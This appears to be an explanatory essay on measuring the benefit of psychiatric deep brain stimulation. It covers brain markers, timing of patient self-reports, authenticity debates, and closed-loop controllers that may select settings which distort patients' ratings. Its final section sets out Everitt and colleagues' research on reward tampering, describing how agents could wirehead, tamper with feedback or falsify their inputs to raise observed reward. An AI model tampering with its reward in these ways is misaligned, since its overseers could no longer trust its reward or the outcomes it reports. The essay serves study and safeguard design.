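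Regular stimulation could not have altered a signal recorded before it began. But the prediction still depends on the HDRS. If people with weak theta were more likely to feel cheerful under stimulation, and therefore described their symptoms more favourably, the recordings would predict HDRS scores just as well. Baseline theta was also related to quality of life after a year, but the same patients reported this in questionnaires.

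During the crossover, ten patients had repeated five-minute recordings. Theta was lower after two weeks of active stimulation than after two weeks of sham, and its correlation with HDRS scores across the recordings was 0.42. Alagapan's study lacks this comparison with sham, but the comparison mainly shows that stimulation changes theta. If stimulation lowers theta and HDRS scores through separate mechanisms, the two will be correlated even if theta has nothing to do with depression. In some patients who had active stimulation first, theta stayed low during sham, possibly because the effects of stimulation carried over.

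The researchers also asked patients how they felt at the time of recording. Across 110 recordings, theta was weakly related to anxiety (a correlation of 0.24) and not significantly related to mood. That fits the bed nucleus's role in anxiety, but it makes theta a doubtful marker of depression as a whole. The cingulate marker, by contrast, correctly did not reflect one patient's rising anxiety, on Alagapan's account. A clinician with both signals might see signs of improvement in one and decline in the other for the same patient.

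Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few patients for rigorous testing across people and that information from the training data may have leaked into the test data. In a later paper from the same trial, *Deep Brain Stimulation Induces Antidepressant Effects by Restoring High‐Fidelity Communication* (2026), Lv, Cao and colleagues built a model from recordings made in the open phase and tested it on recordings from the blinded crossover. They derived some of the model's features by studying how quiet and active periods alternate in the same circuit in mice, which gives those features a source other than patients' ratings. But patients in this trial went through the open phase before the crossover, so the test recordings probably came from people whose earlier recordings were used to build the model.

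### Testing a marker against other outcomes

Alagapan's team began checking their marker in a second group of patients at Mount Sinai in New York. *“Still Depressed” or “Recovering”?* (2023), an article from BBRF, a charity that has funded some of the researchers, says that all the findings must be replicated. *Bridging electrophysiological markers from preclinical to clinical neuropsychiatric research*, an editorial on such signals, calls for replication and independent validation before doctors use a marker to make decisions about individual patients.

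Testing the marker in a second group would address the concern that five patients are too few. But if the researchers again judge the marker by the HDRS, success would show only that it reliably predicts HDRS scores, including any part of those scores that comes from stimulation's effect on judgment. To show that the marker tracks the illness, they would have to fix it and its threshold in advance, then test it against outcomes not used to train it.

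Such a test is most useful in weeks when the marker and the HDRS disagree. Suppose the marker indicates recovery in 40 weeks when the HDRS does not. If patients are sleeping normally and keeping up with work in 30 of those weeks, the marker has probably detected something the ratings missed. If they are in only five, the HDRS was probably right. The outcome must not have the same weakness as the marker, so a step count would be a poor choice if the current makes people restless. Relapse requiring hospital treatment would be a better outcome, although few relapses would occur in a small study.

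As with behavioural tasks, researchers tend to validate new measures against the old scales. *Affective bias predicts changes in depression* describes a task in which ten patients receiving DBS for depression rated the emotions in photographs of faces. Because the patients judged strangers instead of themselves, the task could partly check a brain marker, although stimulation might make strangers look happier too. The researchers compared the results with the HDRS. In *Pallidal alpha activity is an electrophysiological biomarker of symptoms severity*, Vissani tested a brain signal in OCD against the standard severity scale, which clinicians complete by questioning the patient.

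## Asking later, or with stimulation switched off

Researchers keep checking new measures against what patients say, so it matters when they ask the patients. A patient could answer after the first reaction to stimulation has passed, while the current is off, or before the operation. The table lists four designs.

| When the patient answers | What this removes | What can still distort the answer |
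|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months after a change of settings | Passing reactions to the new settings | Lasting effects of the current on judgment |
| During an off period | The current's immediate effect on the answer | Aftereffects, withdrawal, the returning illness, expectation |
| During a blinded off period | The immediate effect and, if blinding works, expectation | Aftereffects, withdrawal, the returning illness |
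| Before treatment, about what they would accept | Every effect of the current | The illness, and not knowing what stimulation feels like |

### Waiting for the first reaction to pass

When stimulation helps people with OCD, their mood often rises within minutes or hours, before their compulsions improve. In *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, de Koning, Figee and colleagues (2016) report that this early lift usually lasts several days. A questionnaire given on the first afternoon would record it, but one given a month later mostly would not.

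Their own experiment shows that a quick improvement can mean little. They studied 15 patients who had received stimulation for more than a year, ten of whom had responded. They switched the stimulators off for a week and then on again, and asked the patients to rate their symptoms from 0 to 10. Half an hour after stimulation resumed, ratings of obsessions had fallen by an average of 51% and ratings of depression by 48%.

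Within two hours of stimulation resuming, eight of the ten responders reported that their obsessive-compulsive symptoms, anxiety and depression had all improved by more than half. So did three of the five patients whom a year of stimulation had not helped much. Those three would have looked like responders from that day's ratings alone. The patients knew stimulation had resumed, so hope may explain some of the improvement.

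One patient had learned to switch his stimulator off every evening and on again every morning, which improved his mood for a while and then eased his OCD during the day. Waiting a month to question him would not have avoided the early lift in mood, because he produced it again every morning.

Asking later removes only the effects that fade. If the current makes a woman less critical of herself for as long as it flows, she will judge herself as leniently after a year as after a week. Other things, such as medication, also change during a year, and some patients have psychotherapy alongside stimulation, so researchers need a comparison group that waits just as long.

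A single late interview can also fall in an unusual week. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, which reports interviews with 18 patients, describes people who improved for weeks and then lost all the benefit for weeks, although their stimulation settings had not changed. For them, several interviews would be much more informative than one.

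### Switching the stimulator off

While stimulation is off, researchers can ask a patient how she is now, as most studies do, or ask her to look back on the weeks when it was on. Only the second question has her judge her condition under stimulation while she is not being stimulated.

In de Koning's study, average OCD severity fell from 33.1 out of 40 before surgery to 19.7 with stimulation, then rose to 28.6 during the week without it, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. The average Hamilton score for depression rose from 13.8 to 26.0 that week. Stimulation had probably been controlling the illness in many of these patients, but the difference between on and off scores can overstate or understate how much it had helped.

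Comparing ratings with stimulation on and off will overstate the benefit if stopping the current makes people worse than they were before treatment. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy augments the effects of deep brain stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a double-blind phase in which researchers stopped stimulation. OCD symptoms returned to their starting level (a relapse), while anxiety and depression became worse than they had been at the start (a rebound). In *Rebound of affective symptoms following acute cessation of deep brain stimulation*, Ooms, Blankers and colleagues (2014) also studied the effects of stopping stimulation abruptly in 16 patients with OCD. Denys co-wrote both that paper and de Koning's, so the two may include some of the same patients.

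Suppose a patient's depression score is 20 before treatment, 12 with stimulation on, and 26 in the first week after it is switched off. The on and off scores differ by 14 points, but treatment improved her score by only 8, and the other 6 points come from stopping stimulation.

Waiting for the rebound to pass may not help. According to the *Lived Experience* interviews, some patients whose compulsions had never improved felt worse with the stimulator off than they had before treatment, and the worsening did not seem to fade with time. For such a patient, comparing stimulation on with stimulation off would make the device look very useful, even if she was barely better than before the operation.

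Comparing scores with stimulation on and off will understate the benefit if the effects continue after the current stops. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* describes a man in a blinded study whose OCD score fell from 22 to 3 within three months. His score was still 3 after another three months, when his psychiatrist found at a routine check that the battery had run flat long before, though nobody could establish when.

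If researchers had compared his scores before and after the battery failed, they might have found no difference and concluded that stimulation did nothing for him. But stimulation may have produced changes that lasted without the current. Or he may have recovered for another reason, which a single case cannot rule out.

These aftereffects make it hard to decide how long an off period should last. Widge and colleagues note that patients relapse slowly over about a week after stimulation stops, and that the rebound lasts well beyond the first hour. A patient who answers after an hour may still be affected by months of stimulation, but if she answers after a week, she may be severely ill again.

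Illness can distort her answers too. De Koning's patients had depression scores nearly twice as high after a week without stimulation. A patient who judges the previous month in that state may remember it as bleaker than it was because of her present mood, or as wonderful by contrast. Switching off stimulation therefore doesn't make her a neutral judge, since she may go from being too cheerful to being too depressed, or to missing the relief she has just lost.

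### Withdrawing stimulation without telling the patient

A patient who knows her stimulator is off may dread a relapse and notice every bad hour. Blinded withdrawal is meant to remove that effect.

*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* reports a small study that included a blinded month without stimulation. Two patients had responded fully to treatment. Their eating disorder, depression and anxiety worsened during that month and improved again when stimulation resumed, which the researchers took as a sign of a genuine effect. Another patient went through a difficult time in her personal life during the on-off comparison. This might have hidden any change in her symptoms and, because the study was small, could have affected the overall result.

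Patients can also get worse while they are still on treatment. *Trajectories of relapse in randomized placebo-controlled trials of treatment discontinuation*, an analysis of antidepressant trials, reports that as many as one in three people who respond to a drug at first may worsen over the next six months. Depression scores followed similar courses in people who stayed on the drug and people who switched to placebo. A relapse after stimulation stops may therefore be unrelated to stopping it.

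For this reason, some patients need to continue stimulation without knowing it. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients worsen after withdrawal and 30 of another 100 worsen while stimulation continues. Withdrawal then accounts for only about 20 of the 50, and some of those 20 may have worsened because of a rebound.

A strong rebound can also reveal the allocation, as may have happened in Bergfeld's crossover. Even if nobody guesses it, the comparison includes any direct effect of the current on how patients judge themselves. To look for that effect, researchers would have to ask patients about the same period twice, once with stimulation on and once with it off.

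### Two periods, each judged twice

Suppose a patient spends one month with stimulation and one without. He then rates how good each month was from 0 to 10, first with the stimulator on and then again with it off.

| | Judged with stimulation on | Judged with stimulation off |
|---|---|---|
| Month with stimulation | 8 | 5 |
| Month without stimulation | 4 | 3 |

Studies usually ask patients to rate each period while they are in it. A patient who rates the stimulated month 8 and the month without stimulation 3 reports a difference of 5 points, but both the month and the state of the person judging it changed between the two ratings.

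With all four ratings, researchers can separate the two. When he judges with the stimulator on, the stimulated month is 4 points better (8 against 4). When he judges with it off, it is 2 points better (5 against 3). The average is 3:

difference between the months = ½ × [(8 − 4) + (5 − 3)] = 3

effect of the judge's state = ½ × [(8 − 5) + (4 − 3)] = 2

The two results always add up to the usual difference, which is 5 points here. On this calculation, 2 of those points come from him judging more generously when the current is on.

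Averaging weights his judgments in the two states equally, which is a choice. Someone who distrusted every judgment made under stimulation would put the benefit at 2 points, and someone who trusted only those judgments would put it at 4. The 3-point average also doesn't measure his illness, because he may rate the stimulated month higher for being more fun even if his symptoms were the same.

The calculation also assumes that the man remembers accurately, because he gives two of the ratings, the 5 and the 4, while recalling a month spent in the other state. Suppose he feels so low with the stimulator off that he forgets many of the good days, and that he would have rated the stimulated month 7 if he had remembered them. The difference between the months would then be 4 points, and the effect of his state only 1. Poor memory would have made the current seem to distort his judgment more than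 it did.

A diary could help if it records facts. An entry like "I felt marvellous" mostly reflects the patient's mood that day, whereas "I washed my hands eleven times and met my brother for lunch" gives him something to judge with stimulation on or off. He could still remember his first rating and repeat it. Researchers should also vary the order of the months and of the judgments between patients, since people may rate a month differently after living through a better or worse one.

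De Koning's study assessed how patients were on stimulation only while they were on it, and how they were off stimulation only while they were off it. It therefore cannot separate a change in the illness from a change in how patients judge it.

### A patient who chose while the stimulator was off

Doctors in the Netherlands had to rely on a patient's judgment with stimulation switched off to decide his treatment. Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had received subthalamic stimulation for three years. The stimulation made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and his doctors considered him incompetent to make decisions.

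Changing the stimulation settings returned the patient's mood to normal and restored his insight and judgment, but it made his Parkinson's symptoms so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both acceptable movement and a sound mind. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017) that the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed.

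The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, bedridden but mentally well, or on a chronic psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move reasonably well. His doctors judged him competent when stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation and was legally committed to the psychiatric ward, in accordance with his wishes.

His choice carries more weight than a request to keep the current on would have if he had made it while manic. He had also lived in both states, whereas a patient who decides before surgery has to imagine one of them. But he decided while unable to leave his bed, which may have made any state in which he could move look attractive.

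His choice shows which of two bad lives he preferred, but not that he approved of his manic behaviour or that his reports during mania were accurate. A man might reasonably accept losing his judgment in exchange for being able to walk, and his doctors could respect that decision while ignoring what he later told them about his finances.

### Approval before treatment or afterwards

When a patient gives one judgment with stimulation on and another with it off, more careful measurement may only confirm that they differ, and someone still has to decide which should count. Philosophers have disagreed about this when stimulation changes a patient's personality, particularly about when such a change is authentic, meaning that it belongs to the person.

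Schermer gives authority to the patient's judgment after her traits have changed. Following work by David DeGrazia and by Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, Schermer holds that the new traits are the patient's own if she identifies with them, knows how they came about and approves of that, and if nobody forced or secretly manipulated her into them. Schermer thinks it would be reassuring if the patient also approved beforehand, and with the stimulator both on and off, but does not require it.

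According to Schermer, Merkel and colleagues take the opposite position in another work, where they hold that a change is authentic only if the patient approves of it before it happens. Merkel is therefore a source for both positions. Stimulation cannot have influenced an approval given before surgery. A doctor could ask, "If a setting made you happy but left you washing for six hours a day, would you want to keep it?"

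The patient would still be ill when answering. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, examined how far depression undermines patients' decisions about treatment. They cite research in which only 5.4% of depressed inpatients consenting to treatment had impaired understanding of it, and 7.6% had impaired reasoning. Patients considering DBS for depression tended to overrate its benefits and underrate its risks, but no more than other patients do when they consider joining research.

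These results support asking depressed people in advance, but a person can understand a treatment and still want it for reasons that doctors cannot accept. Beeker and colleagues describe a 49-year-old woman whose doctors told her that electroconvulsive therapy carried a 1-in-3,000 risk of death. She replied that she hoped to be the one. Beeker and colleagues consider her incompetent to consent, because consent exists to protect people from harm and she was using it to seek harm.

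They are also wary of judging a patient's competence by whether her choice is authentic. Doctors can apply that test only after the patient has decided, so they may be tempted to call a choice inauthentic because they dislike it. Severe illness can also change what people want for understandable reasons. Requiring approval in advance has a similar drawback, because the patient's old preferences could rule out changes that she could not have foreseen and might welcome.

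Stimulation may itself produce a patient's later approval, which makes that approval risky to rely on. Schermer's conditions deal with severe mania, since a manic patient may not be competent to decide, but they work less well for a patient who understands everything her doctors tell her and has become slightly careless. She can know exactly how the change came about and still not mind it, because the stimulation has also made her less likely to mind.

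### What the happy patient's verdict was worth

The woman in Amsterdam who asked Denys to leave her stimulator on had become happy without losing her compulsions. Whether the setting made her life better depends partly on what makes a life go well, and theories of well-being differ on that.

For a hedonist, only experiences of pleasure, happiness and suffering count. The source of the patient's happiness is irrelevant, so the setting improved her life for as long as she felt happy. A hedonist would still want to know how long that was, because the early lift described by de Koning and colleagues lasts only days. Her opinion with the stimulator off would count only as evidence of how she had felt.

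Schermer objects with a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine connected to the brain provides any experiences a person likes. Nozick thought people would refuse to spend their lives attached to it, because they also care about what they really do, what sort of people they are and whether the world around them is real. A stimulator that produces only a happy mood provides even less than the machine.

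The comparison is not entirely fair to the patient, because Nozick's reader would give up an ordinary life for the machine, while the woman in Amsterdam may have had to choose between being happy with compulsions and being miserable with them. Schermer accepts that artificial happiness might be preferable in such a case if doctors had tried all the alternatives.

According to preference theories, people's lives go better when they get what they want, and many versions count only the wants people would have if fully informed. Before treatment, the patient presumably wanted to be rid of her compulsions, and the setting had not achieved that. With the current on, she wanted to keep the setting. More information would not necessarily resolve the conflict, because she could know all the facts in both states and still want different things. A preference theorist would need a further rule about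 which preferences count, and so would still have to choose between prior and later approval.

Schermer favours L. W. Sumner's account, which defines well-being as authentic happiness. A person must experience her life as satisfying, judge that it is going well, know the truth about her circumstances, and hold values that are her own. Schermer thinks the woman would probably not have met these conditions. If she had understood that the current caused her mood and that her compulsions were as disabling as before, she would probably have concluded that her life had not really improved.

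That is a prediction about what the patient would have said, and she might have said the opposite. Schermer allows that if the patient was well informed and still judged her life better overall with stimulation, then it was better. But her judgment would not count if the current had changed her values into ones that were not her own. The account therefore depends on whether the values are hers. Schermer counts them as hers if the patient identifies with them afterwards, but the same current may be acting on her when she does.

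Under Schermer's rule, her wish to keep the setting could be autonomous if she understood where the happiness came from and approved. Under the rule that Schermer attributes to Merkel and colleagues, its autonomy would depend on whether she had approved of such a change in advance, which is not in the newspaper story.

Denys would not have had to keep the stimulator on even if the patient's wish for it was autonomous. In Schermer's view, autonomy gives patients a right to refuse treatment but not to receive any treatment they want, and switching the stimulator off seems justified. Researchers don't need to settle any of this to know whether her OCD improved, because her compulsions had not changed. They would need to if they used a broad score such as quality of life.

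### Patients who felt more like themselves

Patients sometimes find it hard to say whether a change belongs to them. For *Becoming more oneself?*, the philosopher Sanneke de Haan interviewed 18 people with OCD 6 to 91 months after surgery. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed as a person, and one felt less herself.

By Schermer's standard, the thirteen people's answers look like strong evidence that the changes were authentic. But de Haan deliberately chose a varied group, so 13 of 18 cannot be used to estimate how common the experience is. The question was also ambiguous. Some people said they had become a different person and others said they had not, but both meant that the person behind the OCD had emerged.

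Twelve of the patients had wondered how to tell whether a change was really theirs. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before the OCD began, which is difficult for anyone who fell ill young. One man, whom the researchers call Adrian, had been ill since he was 13. He thought his new behaviour must be natural partly because his father used to behave the same way.

One woman judged whether her new behaviour was her own by whether she was pleased with it. This is a poor test when stimulation may improve mood, because the same current could produce both the behaviour and the pleasure she took as evidence that it was hers.

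De Haan and her colleagues criticise Schermer's reliance on identification for a related reason. A patient needs a reason to endorse a new desire. If that reason is a further desire, she needs a reason to endorse that one too, and so on without end. They also point out that drunk people are unlikely to see being drunk as a problem until they sober up. They would keep the patient's assessment central, but have therapists weigh it against what relatives and friends say.

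Relatives do not always settle the matter. Adrian estimated that he had lost 95% of his compulsions, and he enjoyed being more open and spontaneous. His wife was glad that his OCD had improved but felt that he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers and did not notice when he annoyed people. She had never known him without OCD, so she could not say whether this was the man he would have become. His doctors tried other stimulation settings, but the compulsions came back at once.

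People can also recognise a change as their own without liking it. A woman called Janet in the study had lost most of her symptoms, but she had also lost friends because she now spoke her mind, and she disliked how little interest she took in other people. She still thought that this was probably who she was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. If doctors had asked her before surgery whether she wanted to become like this, she might well have said no.

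The one patient who felt less herself had responded to treatment. She had a shorter temper and could no longer do several things at once, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that these changes were new. Her sex drive had also risen so sharply that it seemed to belong to somebody standing next to her. She recognised this increase as foreign while the stimulation was still causing it, and a change of settings then brought her sex drive back to normal.

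## Controllers that optimise a rating, and the theory of reward tampering

The setting that made the woman in Amsterdam happy did not change her compulsions, so Denys switched it off. A controller (the algorithm that chooses or adjusts a stimulator's settings) would have kept that setting if it had been programmed to maximise her happiness rating.

A clinician who tries a few settings may find one that distorts the patient's answers, but only by accident. A controller that tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score will tend to select such a setting, even without a model of the patient's judgment, because a distortion that makes the answers more favourable raises the score just as a real benefit does.

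Some simple statistics show how large the effect can be. For each setting, let

report = benefit + distortion

and let the benefit and the distortion vary independently between settings, each following a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. A setting chosen at random has no distortion on average. The best-scoring of 10 settings has a report about 4.4 points above average, and 2.2 of those points are distortion. For the best of 100 settings, the figures are about 7.1 and 3.5. The search still helps the patient, because the benefit rises too, but the report shows twice the real gain. If distortion varied twice as much as benefit, it would account for four-fifths of the apparent gain.

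Testing each setting more often does not solve this, because it only makes the controller better at finding the setting with the highest reported rating, even when distortion makes that rating the highest.

### What existing controllers optimise

Most closed-loop stimulators do not search for a best score. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) lists the controllers used in research and treatment for six conditions. The approved device for epilepsy delivers current when it detects a pattern that precedes or accompanies a seizure. Parkinson's devices adjust the current when the beta rhythm crosses either of two thresholds, and spinal stimulators for chronic pain respond to the size of the spinal cord's electrical response. None of these signals is a rating. For depression, the review lists one patient and classes the evidence as exploratory.

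*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes that patient, a 36-year-old woman who had been depressed since childhood. Surgeons first implanted ten temporary electrodes. Over ten days she completed 335 rating scales while the researchers looked for brain activity that distinguished her worse periods from her better ones. Gamma activity, a fast rhythm, in the amygdala distinguished them with an area under the curve of 0.82. Stimulating the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum gave the most consistent relief.

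In a second operation, surgeons implanted a permanent device with one lead in each of those places. Whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold, the device delivered six seconds of current, too weak for her to feel. The next morning, her own rating on a six-item depression scale had fallen from 12 to 1. Her score on the clinician-rated MADRS fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days, and several months later it fell below 10, which counted as remission.

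The device's threshold and dose were fixed, so the device itself did no searching. The researchers had already searched, using her ratings. They chose gamma because it tracked what she reported, and the site because her reports improved there. She also preferred that site, which she found "pleasurable/energizing". If the current had made her answers more favourable without relieving her depression, the same procedure could have led to the same site.

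The researchers took precautions against this. They found the marker in recordings made at least an hour before or after any stimulation, they did not tell the patient which site or strength they were testing, and they included sham tests. But the clinicians sometimes knew, and an hour may be too short for the effects of stimulation to wear off.

The closed loop may also have mattered less than it seems. Evening stimulation disturbed her sleep, so the researchers capped the device at 300 bursts a day. She reached the cap on 81% of days, at about 7.40 pm on average, and on those days she received the same 30 minutes of current however she felt. Scangos and colleagues were not testing whether the treatment worked, which would need a controlled trial.

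*Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues, 2025) found only five eligible studies of closed-loop devices in psychiatry, none with more than five participants. Researchers often tracked the benefit by self-report. In a study of two women with binge eating disorder, the researchers also recorded body weight, which does not depend on a patient's judgement of her own eating.

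One limitation in that review was that people with OCD tended to log their symptoms when they were milder and to skip the task when they were worse. If a woman has equal numbers of good days, which she rates 8, and bad days, which she rates 2, her average is 5. If she skips half of the bad days, it rises to 6. A controller that learned from ratings would therefore register an improvement if a setting made her less willing to fill in the questionnaire on bad days, even if every answer she gave was accurate.

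A few controllers have searched for stimulation settings using patients' reports as the score. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, mention one that used reports of pain relief to set two stimulation leads on the surface of the brain, and another that learned from participants' preferences between settings. These come closest to the arrangement in which a controller could choose a setting because it distorts the patient's reports.

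Nagrale and colleagues regard self-report as too slow and noisy for psychiatric programming. Their own controller looks for the electrode contact that makes patients fastest at the Multi-Source Interference Task, the test of cognitive control in which patients pick out the odd digit. They tried several search methods on simulated patients, which they based on data from six people with epilepsy. The most reliable method gives each contact the value

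mean reaction time − √(2 ln *T* / *N*)

where *T* is the number of trials so far and *N* is the number with that contact, and it tries the contact with the lowest value next. In an invented case, after 100 trials, a contact tested 50 times with a mean of 0.90 seconds has a value of 0.47. One tested only 10 times with a mean of 1.00 seconds has a value of 0.04, so the method tries it next although it looks slower. This prevents the search from settling too early on a mediocre contact. It also means that a contact with a strong distorting effect is unlikely to go unnoticed.

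With eight contacts to choose from, a single run found the best contact 47% of the time. Repeating the search over several days and taking a majority vote raised this to nearly 80%. But the simulated patients produced only reaction times, and the researchers assumed that every contact either sped up the answers or did nothing. No contact made the patients careless, so the simulation could not test whether the controller would choose one that did.

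*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, describes a live search in six rats. The rats earned food by following either a light or a fixed side, and the rule changed after five correct choices in a row. After each trial, the controller updated its estimate of how the strength of the current affected reaction time and chose the next strength. Each rat did 775 trials over five days. Reaction times fell in all six rats, about as much as with the best settings from earlier research.

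In a separate group of 15 rats, stimulation shortened reaction times by 59 milliseconds without significantly changing accuracy. A model of the rats' decisions suggested that stimulation made them gather evidence faster, but probably also lowered the amount of evidence they needed before answering. These changes can offset each other in the error rate. For example, if the rats need a fifth less evidence and gather it a quarter faster, they answer sooner with the same accuracy. A controller that minimises reaction time favours both the improved ability and the reduced caution. The researchers also measured accuracy, so they could have noticed if the rats had become much more careless.

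Widge writes in a set of slides, *Target Engagement and Programming in Psychiatric DBS*, that the reaction-time search is before the FDA for feedback and trial planning. Other controllers optimise a brain signal. *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation* (Grado, Johnson and Netoff, 2018) simulates one that searches for the settings that most reduce the beta rhythm in Parkinson's disease. The patient's reports cannot affect that score, but the stimulation might reduce the rhythm without helping the patient move.

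None of these studies shows a controller raising its score by distorting someone's report. This is only mildly reassuring, because the depression device did not search over stimulation settings, Nagrale's patients were simulated, and the rats did not report on their treatment.

### Adding a second measure to the score

The invented settings below show why the obvious precaution of not relying on the report alone may work for a while and then fail. Every number is out of 10, and the controller cannot see the real benefit.

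| Setting | Real benefit | Patient's report | Task score | Average of report and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

With D excluded for now, a controller that maximises the report chooses C, which helps the patient least. A clinician could notice the mistake, because a patient who reports 9 but scores 3 on the task needs a closer look. If the designers tell the controller to maximise the average instead, it correctly chooses A.

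If the search also includes D, a setting that makes the patient cheerful and quick but barely treats the illness, the controller chooses D, even though it is the worst of the four. This time the clinician has no warning, because the report and the task score are both high.

Changing the weights would not help, because D scores higher than A on both measures, and any formula that rewards a higher report and a higher task score will rank D first. The task score was a useful check while the controller was not optimising it, but once the controller also maximises it, a high score may mean only that the search has found a way to raise it.

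The number of settings the controller can try partly determines whether a setting like D exists. Eight contacts, ten strengths, five pulse widths and four frequencies already make 1,600 combinations. Clinicians could restrict the search to a few settings they have examined themselves, but they would miss some good ones.

Clinicians could also keep one measure away from the controller, such as a sister's count of how often the patient washes her hands. Even this measure becomes less useful if they check it too often. Suppose the count wrongly passes a bad setting 10% of the time. If the clinicians restart the search whenever a setting fails this check, and the controller proposes 20 bad settings in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The restarts make the sister's count part of the search, although nobody programmed it into the controller. Clinicians can limit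 the number of restarts, or save another outcome for a single test at the end.

### How reward tampering works

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward the designers intended from the reward the agent observes. The agent maximises the observed reward, so it may gain by interfering with whatever produces that reward.

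Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the reward program mistakenly gives points for rocks. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent switch the value of rocks and of diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects everything, which earns the highest possible reward without doing what the designers wanted.

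Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, while dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can increase its reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason to tamper, but it cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

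For a controller that maximises a patient's rating, the paths are

setting → illness → rating → reward

setting → patient's judgment → rating → reward

The clinicians want the controller to gain reward by relieving the illness, but the diagram also allows it to gain reward by changing the patient's judgment.

Everitt and colleagues describe several forms of tampering:

- In wireheading, the agent changes the program that calculates its reward, or that program's output. A bug in some versions of *Super Mario* lets players run their own code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
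- In feedback tampering, the agent influences the feedback from which the reward function (the rule that produces the reward) is learned or updated. An imaginary agent that receives updates from its manufacturer might write an update that always gives it the maximum.
- In input tampering, the reward function stays as it was but receives false information. An imaginary self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

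They group wireheading and feedback tampering together as reward-function tampering, because both change the function itself.

### Which form fits stimulation of the person reporting

Everitt and colleagues include brain stimulation among their examples of wireheading. In 1950s experiments, rats with an electrode in a pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers have seen similar effects in some people with implanted electrodes. De Koning's patient, who switched his stimulator off every evening so that it would lift his mood again in the morning, is a mild example. In these cases the rat or the person is the agent, but when a controller chooses the settings, the controller is the agent and the patient supplies its score.

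The concept of input tampering fits a controller that maximises the rating a patient enters. The current changes how her rating relates to her illness, much as the faulty receiver changed how the signal related to the car's position. The current does not change the program that turns her rating into a reward. Everitt and colleagues note that designers can test a reward function on any data, but that the relation between the world and the data is harder to test. A patient's judgment is similarly hard to test, because nobody can ask her to rate a thousand possible weeks of her life.

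Feedback tampering is the better description if the controller uses her ratings to learn a reward function representing what she values, and then maximises that function. Distorted ratings would then change the function, and the resulting errors could persist after the distortion had passed. Something similar could happen to a brain marker trained on depression scores if a controller chose the stimulation settings during training.

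A stimulation setting that merely makes a patient careless on a reaction-time task is harder to classify. The clock is accurate and she does answer sooner, so the fault may lie in the choice of score. Everitt and colleagues call that gaming a reward function and treat it as a separate problem from reward tampering.

The comparison with a faulty receiver does not hold when the patient's state of mind is part of what doctors want to change. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relation between the world and the input beyond its intended range. A designer can specify that a robot may turn its camera but may not cover the lens with a picture. Treatment for depression is supposed to change how the patient judges herself, so somebody has to decide how much of that change is intended.

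Widge writes in his slides that patients who receive stimulation of the ventral capsule and ventral striatum still have symptoms but feel more able to ignore them. If their ratings improve for that reason, the same diagram describes a benefit if the aim was to help patients live with their symptoms, and a distortion if the aim was to reduce them.

A patient's judgment also affects her life directly. Many of Everitt and colleagues' results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. But a woman who starts to think better of herself may apply for a job, and the job may help her recover. To cover this, the diagram needs another path:

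setting → patient's judgment → what she does → illness → rating

A controller that acts on her judgment may therefore do her good, and clinicians could not simply forbid it from doing so.

A program can influence the people who evaluate it without using electrodes. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues mentioned the possibility that social-media algorithms affect users' emotions in ways that produce more "likes". If the algorithms do this, and their intended task is to offer useful content, they are already tampering with their reward.

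### What the remedies would require in a clinic

Everitt and colleagues analyse solutions that are meant to remove the agent's reason to tamper. These solutions do not depend on designers being able to shield the reward process from a very capable agent indefinitely. In psychiatric DBS, shielding is difficult even with a simple controller, because the current has to reach circuits for mood and motivation to work.

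**Rewarding a belief about the illness.** One solution to input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera. If its reward depends on how many real diamonds it believes are in the goal area, the pictures don't increase that reward.

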